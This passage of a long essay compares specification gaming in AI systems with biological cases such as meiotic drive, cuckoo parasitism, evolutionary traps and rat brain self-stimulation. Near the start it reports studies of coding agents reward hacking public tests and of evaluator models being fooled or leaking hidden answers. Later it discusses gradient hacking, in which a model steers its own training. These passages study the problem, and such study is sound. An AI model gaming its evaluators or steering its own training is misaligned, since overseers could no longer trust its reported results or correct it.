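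Catching an exploit early also matters. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single cheating program with an inflated score can be chosen as a parent so often that its trick spreads through the population. Its system, Vesper, has a separate agent read every program that passes evaluation and bars suspected cheats from becoming parents.

Language models used as evaluators have further weaknesses. Georgiev and colleagues built a game in which AlphaEvolve's programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function by questioning a cheap language model that had been given the function. The model was instructed not to reveal it, but some questions led it to output the formula. The researchers then restricted its answers to "yes" and "no", which stopped the leak, although many of its answers were still wrong.

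Dharna and colleagues describe two similar fixes. Rainbow Teaming is an evolutionary search for prompts that make a chatbot give unsafe replies. It began to collect odd prompts that led the evaluator to label safe replies as unsafe. The researchers replaced the numerical score with a judge that compares replies, which was harder to exploit. In ACES, which generates programming puzzles, one model wrote comments saying that a simple puzzle required advanced skills, and a second model relied on those comments when it sorted the puzzles. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code.

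### How often it happens

We can't estimate how common exploitation is from these stories. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists and chose 32 of the 90 submissions for what they called a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the experiments that went as planned. Some of the 32 don't involve exploitation, such as the six-legged robot that had to walk without its feet touching the ground and did so upside down, on its elbows. Dharna and colleagues likewise chose their 26 cases because they were surprising.

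There is also a bias toward undercounting exploits. Researchers can report only the exploits they notice, and Lehman and colleagues point out that papers usually describe the final successful experiment and leave out the failures before it. They think a mismatch between the intended and the actual score is probably the most common surprise in their field, and they suggest a survey of how often researchers encounter surprises of any kind.

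*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* gives rates of reward hacking for agents that repeatedly improve a piece of code. The agents could see their scores on a public set of tests, while the researchers hid a second, more realistic set. The study covered three leading models and thousands of runs. On KernelBench, 73.8 per cent of the optimizations raised the public score without any gain on the hidden tests. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm-design problems, the figure was 46.8 per cent.

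These percentages probably overstate deliberate cheating. A program that happens to suit the public tests counts the same as one that tampers with the evaluator, and the optimizer's curse would produce some programs of the first kind even with an honest agent. The percentages also come from code-writing agents on two benchmarks, so we can't infer from them how often a population of simulated creatures would exploit its score.

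The share of cases that showed a gain only on the public tests rose from 26.4 per cent after 10 steps of optimization to 57.8 per cent after 100, as Shah's position would lead us to expect. The researchers also had the agents criticize their own work, either at random moments or after a sudden jump in the score. This cut the KernelBench rate by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases, but had no consistent benefit on ALE-Bench and sometimes made the problem worse.

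## Genes that spread at the organism's expense

Most genes spread by helping the organism that carries them to reproduce. A selfish genetic element is a stretch of DNA that spreads by biasing its own inheritance, even when this harms its carrier. Such elements are nature's best candidates for cheating natural selection. In wild mice, some genes get around the rule about which genes go into eggs and sperm, whereas Sims's simulated creatures exploited a faulty fitness function, which mice don't have.

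### Fair meiosis

Meiosis is the cell division that produces gametes. A mouse has two copies of most chromosomes, one from each parent, and puts only one into each gamete. An animal with two different alleles of a gene is a heterozygote, and one with two identical alleles is a homozygote. When meiosis is fair, each allele of a heterozygote goes into half of its gametes. According to *Recombination shapes the diversification of the wtf meiotic drivers*, meiosis is fair for most genes in most sexual species.

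If a heterozygote has n offspring, and a share k of its working gametes carry a particular allele, then on average k × n of the offspring inherit that allele. Fair meiosis fixes k at 0.5, so an allele can reach more offspring only by increasing the number its carrier has.

A meiotic driver is an allele that increases its own k, the share of a carrier's offspring that inherit it. If a male with one copy of an ordinary allele has ten pups, the allele reaches five of them on average. A driver with a k of 0.9 reaches 7.2 even if it cuts his litter to eight. It would have to cut the litter by more than 44 per cent before it reached fewer pups than the ordinary allele.

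### Poisons and antidotes

The t-haplotype of house mice is a block of linked genes that takes up about a third of chromosome 17. A male with one copy makes equal numbers of sperm with and without it. But the block's genes disrupt a protein that sperm need to swim, and only the sperm that carry the block have an antidote. In *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026) report that such a male passes the block to 90 to 100 per cent of his offspring. A female with one copy passes it to the usual half.

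The poison helps t to spread only if the antidote is inherited with it. Chromosomes normally swap pieces during meiosis, which could produce sperm that have the poison genes and no protection. In t, several stretches of the chromosome are reversed, which largely prevents swapping. With so little swapping, harmful mutations in the block are also harder to remove. Embryos with two copies of the same variety of t usually die in the womb, while males with two different varieties survive but are sterile.

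*Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* found that litters shrank from about seven pups to four when a carrier mated with another carrier instead of a normal mouse. Drive should cause a loss of about this size, because half the mother's eggs and 90 per cent of the father's working sperm carry t, so 45 per cent of embryos have two copies. Earlier studies had also found that male carriers were about 20 per cent less fertile, but this study found no such loss when females mated with a single male.

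In the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, Segregation Distorter (SD) kills sperm that contain Responder, a long run of repeated DNA that SD chromosomes lack. In *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025) used an SD chromosome that passed to all of a male's offspring when nothing suppressed it.

In fission yeast, a single gene can make both a poison and its antidote. *wtf genes are prolific dual poison-antidote meiotic drivers* (Nuckolls, Bravo Núñez and colleagues, 2017) describes one such gene, wtf4. Meiosis in yeast produces four spores. The poison gets into all of them, but the antidote is concentrated in the spores that inherit wtf4, and the others die. In one cross, 87 per cent of the surviving spores had a genetic marker close to the gene.

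A male mouse makes more sperm than he needs, so when t disables the half that lack it, t can end up in more offspring than it otherwise would. When a driver in yeast kills the two of a cell's four spores that lack it, it is still in only two spores. Unless those survivors benefit from the deaths, the driver gains only by removing competitors, which has little effect while the driver is rare. If every heterozygote loses all its driver-free spores and the driver does no other harm, a driver at 1 per cent of gene copies rises to only 1.01 per cent in a generation, while one at 50 per cent rises to 67 per cent.

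### A chromosome that destroys its companions

*Genome Silencing and Elimination* describes the most extreme case, a "genome parasite" called paternal sex ratio (PSR). PSR is a small extra chromosome in the jewel wasp *Nasonia vitripennis*, and wasps inherit it only through sperm.

In these wasps, unfertilized eggs develop into males with one set of chromosomes, and fertilized eggs into females with two. A female normally fertilizes about 80 per cent of her eggs. If the sperm contains PSR, the father's other chromosomes fail to separate properly at the embryo's first division and are soon lost, as Lee, Seo and colleagues (2023) describe in *Ability of a selfish B chromosome to evade genome elimination*. Only the mother's set of chromosomes and PSR survive, so the egg develops into a son who carries PSR. Because the unfertilized eggs also become sons, the whole brood is male.

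Since sons normally get no genes from their father, a male wasp's ordinary genes can reach the next generation only through his daughters. A male with PSR has no daughters, so his ordinary genes are not passed on, while PSR gets into about 80 of every 100 eggs his mate lays. Those eggs become sons that carry PSR alongside their mother's chromosomes, which PSR will destroy in turn when the sons mate. At least one gene on PSR, haploidizer, is necessary for destroying the chromosomes. When researchers reduced its activity in the testes, fewer embryos lost their father's chromosomes.

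### How far a driver can spread

A simple model shows how much damage drive can do. The driver enters a share k of a heterozygote's gametes, in both sexes, and kills every organism with two copies before birth. If p is the driver's share of all gametes and gametes meet at random, then p² of the zygotes (fertilized eggs) have two copies and die, 2p(1 − p) have one, and (1 − p)² have none.

The survivors make up 1 − p² of the zygotes, which is (1 − p)(1 + p). The share of survivors with one copy is therefore 2p(1 − p) divided by (1 − p)(1 + p), or 2p/(1 + p). They put the driver into a share k of their gametes, so in the next generation

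p′ = 2kp / (1 + p)

While the driver is rare, 1 + p is close to 1, and p grows by a factor of about 2k per generation. With k at 0.9, a driver that starts in 1 per cent of gametes is in 57 per cent of them nine generations later. It stops spreading when 1 + p equals 2k, which gives

p = 2k − 1

For k = 0.9, p settles at 0.8, and 0.8², or 64 per cent, of zygotes die in every generation. With fair meiosis, the same allele would disappear. As k approaches 1, so does p, and hardly any zygotes survive. *Novel stressors and trait variation determine X-linked meiotic drive frequency* mentions a similar danger from drivers on sex chromosomes. Early models predicted that some would spread to every member of a population and wipe it out by leaving too few matings.

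The real t-haplotype drives only in males, so it is less destructive. If its k is 0.9, two-thirds of adults should end up with one copy, and t should make up a third of all copies of the chromosome. A third of eggs and 60 per cent of working sperm would then carry it, and 20 per cent of zygotes would die. In the wild, however, t makes up only 5 to 15 per cent of copies (Manser, Lindholm and colleagues, 2011, *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*). Even at 15 per cent, only about 4 per cent of zygotes would die under random mating.

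Manser and colleagues looked for the reason in a barn near Zurich, where they sampled 2,177 pups between 2003 and 2008. The frequency of t fell over those years, although females with one copy lived longer than females without it. The researchers suspected that t declined because females mated with more than one male. t disables nearly half of a male carrier's sperm, so he does badly when they compete with another male's. In two earlier studies of shared litters, such males fathered only 17 and 22 per cent of the pups, though the studies covered just eleven litters in total.

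In their model, the shortage of sperm alone reduced the share of carriers by only about a fifth, even if every female mated twice. The reduction was much larger if the carriers' remaining sperm also competed poorly, and simulations that included this could reproduce the decline in the barn. Multiple mating is not the only possible explanation. Larracuente, Gould and Dyer (2026), in *Highlighting the genetics of natural and synthetic selfish elements*, describe newer models that include a range of ecological factors and also match the low frequencies.

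### Whether drivers exploit anything

Biologists readily describe drivers as cheats. *Genetic conflicts and the case for licensed anthropomorphizing* says that selfish genetic elements work by "subverting the normal rules of replication and inheritance". Whether this counts as exploitation depends on whether we consider the gene or the organism.

At the level of the gene, the spread of the t haplotype in mice does not exploit the selection criterion. The criterion is how many descendants inherit a variant, and many mice do inherit t.

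At the level of the organism, t does get round a rule that nearly every gene in the mouse depends on. Fair meiosis ties each gene's success to that of the whole animal, because a gene that cannot change k can spread only by increasing n. t gains by breaking this rule. This is exploitation by one part of the organism, much like a relay runner improving his own time while his team loses, though in the wasp the rest of the team is destroyed.

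Drive also makes an allele's rapid spread an unreliable sign that it helps its carriers. Biologists use this sign, and under fair meiosis it is usually right, leaving aside chance and neighbouring genes. It would be badly wrong for t. A breeder who tried to get healthier mice by selecting for whichever alleles were becoming more common could end up with smaller litters.

### The parliament of genes

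The biologist Egbert Leigh suggested why animals work as well as they do even though genes can gain by harming their carriers. A selfish element reduces the reproduction of all the other genes in the body, so a mutation in any of them that suppresses the element will tend to spread. Such a mutation is likely to turn up because the other genes are far more numerous. Leigh compared the genes to a parliament in which the majority outvotes a small cabal.

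Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, tested this argument with mathematical models and simulations. They considered genetic elements that spread by shifting some trait of the organism away from its best value. One example is a gene on the X chromosome that kills sperm carrying a Y. A father passes his X only to his daughters, so the gene spreads when he has more daughters. Most of his other genes leave fewer copies, because he has less sperm and because daughters have fewer offspring on average than sons when females outnumber males.

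In the model, a suppressor spreads when it reduces the organism's fitness less than the distorter does. Suppose suppression reduces fitness by 1 per cent. A distorter that reduces fitness by 10 per cent is then suppressed and disappears, while one that reduces it by 0.5 per cent persists but does little harm. Selection also favours stronger versions of a mild distorter, as long as the extra transmission outweighs the extra harm to carriers. These versions are more likely to do enough harm for a suppressor to spread.

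New distorters keep arising, so suppression takes time. Scott and West estimated the average distortion over the long run as

strength of a distorter × (rate of new distorters / rate of new suppressors)

The rates at which distorters and suppressors arise depend on how many genes would benefit from each. By one calculation, about 4 per cent of human genes would gain from a surplus of daughters. If mutations produce distorters and suppressors equally often per gene, the average distortion is 0.04/0.96, or about 4 per cent of what an unsuppressed distorter would cause.

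Flies provide good evidence that suppressors spread. In *Drosophila simulans*, an X-linked gene called Dox disrupts sperm that carry a Y, so more than 80 per cent of an affected male's offspring are female. This rarely happens in nature, because most flies have a suppressor called Nmy, which arose as a copy of Dox and produces small RNA molecules that silence the original. Populations of this species with stronger sex-ratio distorters also tend to have stronger suppression, and researchers have observed suppression evolve in laboratory populations with an X-linked driver. Crosses between fly species sometimes produce a skewed sex ratio because they separate a hidden driver from its suppressor.

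SD offers further support. Chang and colleagues crossed their SD chromosome with 90 strains of flies from North Carolina. Only two strains seemed to have lost the target. Among the other 88, SD's share of the offspring fell below 90 per cent in 74. Some of those strains had fewer copies of the target, but more than half of all the strains had suppressors elsewhere in the genome. SD males with one strong suppressor averaged 225 offspring, compared with 104 for those without it, so a suppressor can greatly increase the number of offspring an SD male has. Suppressors probably help to explain why SD is in fewer than 10 per cent of chromosomes in wild populations. *Large-Scale Selective Sweep among Segregation Distorter Chromosomes* (Presgraves, Gérard and colleagues, 2009) mentions earlier estimates of 1 to 5 per cent. But suppressors are also common in some places without SD, such as Texas,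 so they may not all have spread by counteracting it.

The yeast genes also have suppressors, some of which are former drivers. *A suppressor of a wtf poison-antidote meiotic driver acts via mimicry* describes one that protects spores by imitating the driver's antidote.

The main evidence against Leigh's argument is that some drivers seem to have escaped suppression for a very long time. The t-haplotype is probably between 1.5 and 2 million years old, and researchers have reported suppressors in laboratory mice but found hardly any in the wild. An old sex-ratio driver in another fruit fly, *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, has no known suppressor. Presgraves and colleagues say it is unclear why some drivers provoke suppressors and others do not. *The wtf meiotic driver gene family has unexpectedly persisted* reports that this yeast gene family has lasted for more than 100 million years. Suppression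 may also be incomplete in the case of Stellate, a driver in *D. melanogaster*. Biologists long thought that other genes had largely silenced it, but Larracuente and colleagues report new evidence that it is still active.

We can't tell from a list of known drivers what share of all drivers end up suppressed, because active ones that skew the sex ratio are easy to notice, while weak or silenced ones may go undetected for decades. Most reports of drive in humans are preliminary or contradictory, so nobody knows whether humans have any drivers.

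Scott and West also deliberately leave out drivers such as SD, which gain by damaging rival sperm and do not need to alter a trait of the animal. They do so because such drivers gain nothing from a worse eye or a slower leg, and would spread faster if they harmed their carriers less. This is a fair reason if the question is why animals look well designed. But two mice with t still lose about 40 per cent of their litter, even if their eyes and legs work well. The parliament of genes explains why selfish elements rarely spoil an animal's traits, but it explains less well why animals don't lose more offspring to them. For t, the harm done by drive itself, such as dead embryos and weak sperm, seems to limit it more than suppression does.

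### Meiotic drive and gradient hacking

Some alignment researchers see a parallel between meiotic drive and gradient hacking, the conjecture that part of a neural network could steer its own training. In one version, the model understands that it is in training and chooses its outputs so that gradient descent doesn't change its goals. That would be exploitation by the product, and meiotic drivers provide no evidence about it because they don't understand inheritance. Drive is more relevant to another version, in which a circuit inside the network persists or grows without understanding anything, even though it makes the model worse.

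A circuit could spread as t does only if gradient descent had rival versions of the circuit, a step that passed on some versions and not others, and a way for a version to affect that step without improving the model's output. Ordinary gradient descent has none of these. It adjusts all the parameters of a single model at once, so two versions of a circuit never compete to be passed on, and nothing corresponds to k.

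A circuit might still go unchanged during training. Gradient descent alters a parameter only if a small change in it would affect the loss. In the toy model of flat prices, suppose θ is 3, the correct value, and we add a faulty circuit whose output stays at 1 when its own parameters change slightly. The slope of the loss is zero for those parameters, so training doesn't change them. The rest of the model multiplies the circuit's output by a weight c and adds the result to the price. If c is 2, the model prices a flat worth 6 at 8.

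Training can still change c, even though the circuit is safe. With the loss and learning rate used before, and θ held at 3, the slope for c equals c, so each step reduces c by a tenth. It goes from 2 to 1.8 and then towards zero, until the faulty circuit has no effect. The weight c acts as a suppressor, and training doesn't need a chance mutation to produce it. House mice have apparently gone more than a million years without a mutation that suppresses t effectively.

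A harmful circuit could last longer if it were so entangled with a useful one that every small change to either increased the loss, much as harmful mutations are trapped inside the t-haplotype. But the circuit would survive because the model was at a local minimum of the loss, where removing the circuit gradually would hurt performance. It would have no means of spreading further.

The comparison fits better when a learning system scores its parts separately. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko, a program that invented rules of thumb and gave each one a worth score, which rose when the rule led to useful discoveries. One rule listed itself as the discoverer of other rules' findings, and its score became very high although it had contributed nothing. Eurisko's scoring let rules succeed without helping the program as a whole. Fair meiosis mostly prevents genes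 from succeeding this way in an organism.

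## Organisms that exploit proxy signals, their own or another's

An animal choosing a mate or a meal can't perceive how many descendants each option would bring, so its nervous system relies on cues, such as a colour, smell or sound that usually accompanied a good outcome for its ancestors. These cues are proxies for fitness, and they can be exploited even though fitness itself can't, since wild organisms have no fitness score to falsify.

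A cue can be useful without being right every time. Suppose a male beetle gains 10 units of fitness by approaching a real female and loses 1, through wasted time, by approaching anything else. If a share g of the things that show the cue are females, approaching them has a net benefit on average when 10g is greater than 1 − g, or when g is above 1/11. Selection can therefore favour a male that is wrong nine times out of ten. That benefit disappears if g falls to 1/11 or lower, which can happen because another organism imitates the cue or because the environment happens to change.

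### Cuckoos and orchids

A common cuckoo lays her egg in the nest of a smaller bird. The chick usually hatches first and, still naked and blind, pushes the other eggs and chicks out. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) reports that the foster parents then feed it for about 20 days in the nest and two more weeks after it leaves, as it grows to six times their weight. They bring it about as much food as they would bring a brood of their own.

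Nicholas Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble tested how one chick manages this. They put a single blackbird or song thrush chick, as heavy as a young cuckoo, into reed warbler nests. The warblers fed it less than they would a cuckoo, so size alone was not the explanation. When the researchers played a cuckoo's begging calls through a loudspeaker by the nest whenever the chick begged, the warblers fed it as much as they would a cuckoo. A recording of a whole brood of warblers had the same effect. At ordinary warbler nests, a recording of one warbler chick did not make the parents bring more food, so they were not just responding to extra noise.

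The cuckoo chick's calls work because they are fast. A warbler chick calls about 0.3 times a second and a brood about 3.6 times, while a lone cuckoo calls 5.6 times. In *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo*, Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999) tested the common belief that parents couldn't resist the cuckoo's bright red mouth. They reddened the mouths of ordinary nestlings in three host species, and the parents gave them no extra food. Reed warblers judge their chicks' hunger from both the open mouths they see and the calls they hear. A cuckoo shows them only one mouth, but its rapid calling makes up for the missing ones. Using a second signal therefore doesn't protect the parents if an excess of one signal can compensate for a shortage of the other.

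Warbler chicks could also gain by calling faster, but less than a cuckoo would. A chick in a brood of four would bear the whole burden of its extra calling and share the extra food with three siblings, whereas the cuckoo eats everything itself. Exaggerated calls can also reduce parental care, as *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* reports for a species that brood parasites rarely use.

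Some orchids exploit the cues male insects use to find mates. The early spider orchid offers no nectar, but male mining bees try to copulate with its flowers and carry pollen from one to the next. In 1999 Florian Schiestl and his colleagues showed that the flower gives off much the same blend of waxy hydrocarbons as a virgin female bee. When they put the blend on scentless dummies, males tried to mate with the dummies too.

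The cuckoo and the orchid each exploit another organism, and neither needs to understand what it imitates. The signal that fails is in the victim's nervous system.

### Why victims go on being fooled

A pair of warblers that raises a cuckoo gets no chicks of its own from that nest, so selection acts against hosts that are fooled. There is good evidence that hosts have evolved in response. Many of the birds that cuckoos use throw strange eggs out of their nests, but birds that cuckoos can't use, because they nest in holes or feed their young on seeds, rarely do.

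Cuckoos have evolved in turn. Davies and Michael Brooke put model eggs into reed warbler nests and found that the warblers were more likely to reject an egg if it looked unlike their own, appeared before they had begun to lay, or arrived at dawn. A cuckoo lays a matching egg in the afternoon, during the warblers' laying period, and leaves in less than ten seconds. The dunnock never rejects eggs, and the cuckoos that use it lay brown speckled eggs among its plain blue ones. Female cuckoos may also imitate the call of a sparrowhawk. *Female Cuckoo Calls Deceive Their Hosts by Evoking Nest-Leaving Behavior* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) reports that oriental reed warblers left their nests more often when played recordings of a female cuckoo than of a male cuckoo or a dove. Hosts also have alarm calls, and Semafor's *Different bird species understand anti-cuckoo warning calls* (2025) reports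 that 21 species on four continents make a similar whine when they see a brood parasite.

It is harder to explain why so many hosts accept foreign eggs. One reason is that rejecting them is risky. A reed warbler that tries to remove a well-matched cuckoo egg picks the wrong egg about 30 per cent of the time, and even when it picks the right one it breaks half an egg of its own on average. Davies gives the average number of the warblers' own eggs that survive under each policy:

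| | No cuckoo egg in the nest | Cuckoo egg in the nest |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every egg | 4 | 0 |
| Reject suspicious eggs | 3.6 | 1.75 |

If a share q of nests contain a cuckoo egg, accepting is worth 4(1 − q) and rejecting is worth 3.6(1 − q) + 1.75q. The two values are equal when q is about 19 per cent. Across Britain, cuckoos use only about 6 per cent of reed warbler nests, so a warbler with no other information does better to accept. In the experiments, warblers accepted 97 per cent of well-matched model eggs. When the researchers set a stuffed cuckoo on the nest, rejection rose to 56 per cent.

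The warblers also adjust to how common cuckoos are. At Wicken Fen in eastern England, the share of nests with a cuckoo egg fell from 22 per cent in 1985 to between 2 and 6 per cent in 1995–97. Over the same period, the warblers' rejection of badly matched eggs fell from 75 to 25 per cent. Davies thinks this was too fast for genetic change, so individual warblers were probably responding to the lower risk.

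A similar argument explains why warblers that can spot a strange egg will feed a cuckoo chick that looks very different from their own. Suppose a warbler learned what its chicks look like from its first brood and rejected any later chick that looked different. If its first nest contained a cuckoo, the warbler would see only the cuckoo chick and would reject its own young for the rest of its life. The biologist Arnon Lotem showed that a parent does better to accept any chick in its nest. Learning to recognize eggs is less risky because the bird sees its own eggs next to the cuckoo's.

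Other hosts seem to accept foreign eggs because they have had too little time to evolve a defence. Cowbirds, which also lay in other birds' nests, have spread through North America over the last two hundred years as people cleared the forests. Of 51 cowbird hosts tested in North and South America, 27 rejected fewer than a quarter of badly matched eggs, compared with 15 of 58 cuckoo hosts in Europe and Africa. Grassland birds, which have lived with the brown-headed cowbird for longest, reject more eggs than forest birds that have only recently met it. Davies concludes that both kinds of case probably exist.

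Someone who designs a grader faces the same trade-off as the warblers, because a stricter test also rejects more honest work. When cheats are rare, the best available policy may be one that a cheat can fool. But a warbler that is fooled loses offspring, so warblers' defences can evolve. A reward model has no such built-in correction when a chatbot's reply fools it, so somebody else has to notice the error and fix it.

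### Cues that fail without an exploiter

Herring gulls prefer a model egg that is slightly larger and more finely speckled than their own. Biologists call this a supernormal stimulus because it triggers a stronger response than the natural object does. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen made the idea famous with experiments on gull chicks, which peck at their parent's bill to get food. The chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. No parent has ever looked like that rod, so selection never acted against the chicks' response to it.

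The best-known example outside the laboratory comes from Western Australia, where Gwynne and Rentz saw male jewel beetles trying to mate with brown beer bottles (*Beetles on the Bottle*, 1983). They suggested that the colour of the glass and the way its small bumps reflected light attracted the males, because both resemble those of a female's wing cases. To test the attraction, they laid four bottles on open ground. WGBH's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) recounts that two of the bottles attracted beetles within half an hour, and that six males mounted them in all. None left until the researchers removed it. Another male stayed on his bottle while ants bit his genitals. The bottles had long been dry, so beer wasn't the attraction.

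The case of the beetles and the bottle is an evolutionary trap, in which a once reliable cue now leads an organism to a harmful choice. It isn't exploitation in the sense used here, because the bottle gains nothing. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, attribute such traps to sudden changes that people make to an environment. Examples in Robertson, Rehage and Sih (2013), *Ecological novelty and the emergence of evolutionary traps*, include albatrosses that die from eating colourful floating plastic and mayflies that lay their eggs on a shop window. Mayflies find water by the way its surface polarizes light, and glass polarizes light too. Robertson, Campbell and colleagues (2017), in *The interface of ecological novelty and behavioral context*, describe the same effect in asphalt under street lamps, which can make a lit road look like water to mayflies.

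A trap can form when something bad begins to display the old cue, as the bottle and the window do, or when the cue still picks out the same thing but that thing has become worse. For example, a pond that was once a good place for frogs to lay eggs may look the same in spring but now dry out before the tadpoles have grown. Robertson, Rehage and Sih explain differences in animals' first responses partly by how closely a new cue matches those their species evolved with. The past consequences of each kind of mistake also matter, as in the calculation for the male beetle. If males lost far more offspring by ignoring a female than by approaching something else, they will have evolved to approach almost anything brown and shiny.

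### Learning and evolving out of traps

Almost all animals can learn, but Greggor, Trimmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* that the most common of these mistakes are hard to correct by learning. Some mistakes kill the animal the first time it makes them. With others, the animal never sees the result, as when a frog lays her eggs and leaves before the pond dries. An animal that wrongly avoids a good food never tastes it, so it never learns that the food is good.

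Mistakes that feel like successes are the hardest to correct through learning. Gannets learn to follow fishing boats because the discarded fish are an easy meal. The discards are unsuitable for their chicks, but the adults still fill their stomachs on each trip. Learning makes the mistake worse because the birds learn from a full stomach, which is no longer a good proxy for finding food that suits their chicks. Intelligence doesn't reliably prevent such mistakes either, and Greggor and colleagues give people's attraction to sugar and fat as an example.

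Other animals escape evolutionary traps. Prey often avoid a new predator at once if it resembles one they already avoid, and some chimpanzees have learned to deactivate hunters' snares. Evolution can also narrow the range of things that trigger a response if some animals already respond more selectively and the cue still carries useful information. The cowbird's grassland hosts appear to have escaped this way, while many of its forest hosts have not. We can't infer a general rate of escape from these examples, because biologists have more reason to study a trap that persists than a mistake that animals quickly stop making.

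### Rats that stimulate their own brains

The beetle responds to a false female, but nothing suggests that he is trying to produce a signal in his own brain. Rats in brain-stimulation experiments come closer to that. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported that electric current in certain parts of a rat's brain could act as a reward. In the usual set-up, described in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958), a rat has a thin electrode in its brain, and pressing a pedal delivers a shock of half a second at most. When the pedal did nothing, rats pressed it about 25 times in the first hour and no more than about five times an hour after that. When it stimulated a rewarding area, they pressed it at least 200 times an hour, and up to 7,000 times with the electrode in one part of the midbrain. One rat pressed more than 2,000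 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, then resumed at the same rate.

To test whether the rats were seeking the stimulation or had merely developed a compulsion in a small box, Olds put the pedal at the end of a maze. On the first run of each day, before receiving any current that day, the rats took over 100 seconds on day one, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three days, so they were remembering a goal and heading for it. In another test, rats had to cross an electrified grid to reach the next pedal, and they endured more painful shocks for brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would endure for a meal. After its first stimulation, a rat would sniff in every corner and handle whatever it came across until it hit the pedal again.

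This is exploitation by the product, because the rat looks for ways to get the signal. Unlike the runner who checked the stopwatch and understood the fault she was using, the rat needs only to learn what the pedal does. It needn't know that the signal is in its brain or that the signal normally accompanies food. The experimenters also built the pedal, which no wild rat has.

Not all the rats sought as much of the signal as they could get. Some with electrodes in the forebrain slowed down sharply when they had access all day. One that pressed 1,000 times when it had access for an hour a day pressed only about 1,000 times when it had access for 24 hours. Stein and Ray (1959) gave rats two levers that both delivered a pulse, but one slightly raised the current for the next press and the other lowered it. The rats switched between the levers and kept the current within narrow bounds. This doesn't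 prove that they had enough reward, because a stronger current also spreads to neighbouring cells, and Olds found places where those cells made the stimulation unpleasant.

A more recent experiment separates a signal that teaches an animal from one that the animal pursues. Midbrain dopamine neurons fire in a brief burst, at about 10 to 20 pulses a second, when something unexpected happens that an animal should learn about. In *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons* (2024), Millard, Hoang and colleagues used light to make these neurons fire in genetically modified rats. Six rats got 20 pulses a second, close to the natural rate, and five got 50, well above it. Each rat had one lever for stimulation and another for sugar pellets.

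Both groups pressed for stimulation when every press delivered it. When a reward took five or ten presses on average, the 20-pulse rats largely stopped pressing for stimulation but kept working for sugar, while the 50-pulse rats kept working for both. The researchers then played sounds that the rats had learned to associate with each reward. The sound for 50-pulse stimulation made rats press the stimulation lever in particular, just as the sound for sugar made them press the sugar lever. The sound for 20-pulse stimulation had no such effect. In another experiment, however, stimulation at 20 pulses a second caused rats to learn that a sound predicted food when they would normally have ignored the sound as redundant.

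A nearly natural burst of dopamine can change what a rat learns without becoming something it will work hard for. This fits Alex Turner's view that reward can shape an agent without becoming its goal. The groups were small, though, and rats will press thousands of times for the weaker stimulation if every press delivers it. The result for 50 pulses is less comforting, because the same neurons can provide a goal when an experimenter drives them beyond their usual range.

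### Who avoids a signal that fools them

Drugs let people do chemically what Olds did with a wire. Cocaine raises the level of dopamine in the brain, and users generally know that the pleasure comes from the drug rather than from something good happening to them. People learned to extract cocaine from coca leaves, and then to smoke and inject it for a faster effect. This is a clearer case than the rats of a product of selection exploiting a proxy signal, because people understand what causes the signal and have searched for better ways to cause it.

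Most people don't spend their lives this way, however. In the US National Comorbidity Survey of the early 1990s, about one in six people who had ever used cocaine had become dependent on it, and many more people had never tried it. Some people refuse it because they foresee that it would make them care less about their work or their children. Some heavy drinkers take disulfiram, a medicine that makes them ill if they drink, to help them keep to a decision they made while sober.

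Such people avoid inputs that fool their own values, as Turner expects reflective agents to do. His example in *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* is a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. Knowing this, the man avoids the house and tries to rid himself of the impulse.

A male jewel beetle can't guard against his attraction to bottles, and he stays on one even when it hurts him. A reed warbler does guard against strange eggs, but selection and simple learning account for that, and nothing suggests that it reflects on its own weaknesses. A rat can't foresee the first electrical stimulation of its brain, and afterwards it wants another. From the rat's point of view, nothing has gone wrong. To regard the stimulation as a fraud, it would have to distinguish the signal from what the signal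 used to accompany, and care about what is now missing.

People can make that distinction, but it isn't always enough. If values are influences on decisions, as Turner holds, a craving is a value too. An addict who carefully plans how to get money and find a dealer is using foresight to satisfy that craving. Turner allows for this when he says that agents protect the values that are active at the time. Disulfiram works only if the drinker takes it before giving in to the craving, and many people stop taking it.

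The online discussion *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* contains a similar disagreement. One participant could not think of a design for a powerful reinforcement learner that wouldn't search for inputs that fool its own value function. Another replied that an agent with good values and even a little reflection would have no reason to use its planning ability that way. The human cases show that such restraint is possible, which counts against the first participant's view if he meant it to cover every reflective agent. They also show that people who fully understand the danger can still fail to restrain themselves.

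An agent that never tries to fool its own values may still need values that are hard to fool if others stand to gain by fooling them. Even perfect restraint would cover only the inputs the agent seeks out itself. A warbler doesn't seek out cuckoos, for example, but cuckoos lay eggs in its nest, and selection has shaped their eggs and calls over many generations to fool warblers.

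## Whether organisms pursue fitness or its proxies

An animal that follows cues to food, mates and young might do so with the goal of leaving many descendants, or it might just respond to the cues without that goal. The two kinds of animal behave alike as long as the cues are reliable. Biologists have disagreed about which description to use, especially for people.

### Adaptation-executers

The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides defended the second description in *The Past Explains the Present* (1990). Past selection built adaptations, which are mechanisms that solved problems the animal's ancestors faced repeatedly. The animal now uses these mechanisms in its present surroundings. If those resemble the ancestral ones in the ways that matter, its behaviour will promote its fitness, and otherwise it may not. Tooby and Cosmides later called such organisms adaptation-executers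 rather than fitness-maximizers.

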